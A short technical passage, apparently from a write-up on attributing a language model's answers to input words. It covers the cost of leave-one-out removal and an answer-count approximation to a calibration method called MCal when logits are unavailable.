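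At that rate, leave-one-out on a 100-word question takes 40,400 responses, including those for the complete question. If the question has six sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes 2,800. Testing many words also produces some large differences by chance, so repeating the test for the words that seem to matter is worthwhile.

MCal needs a logit for every class, and Sridhar and colleagues leave the case without logits to future work. A rough version can use answers alone, by counting how often each answer to a reduced prompt occurs with each answer to the complete one. If 40% of the prompts that produce "B" after a random removal produced "A" when complete, a change from "A" to "B" is weak evidence that the missing word mattered. The counts have the same limitation as MCal, since they describe random removals and treat every "B" alike, whichever word is missing.
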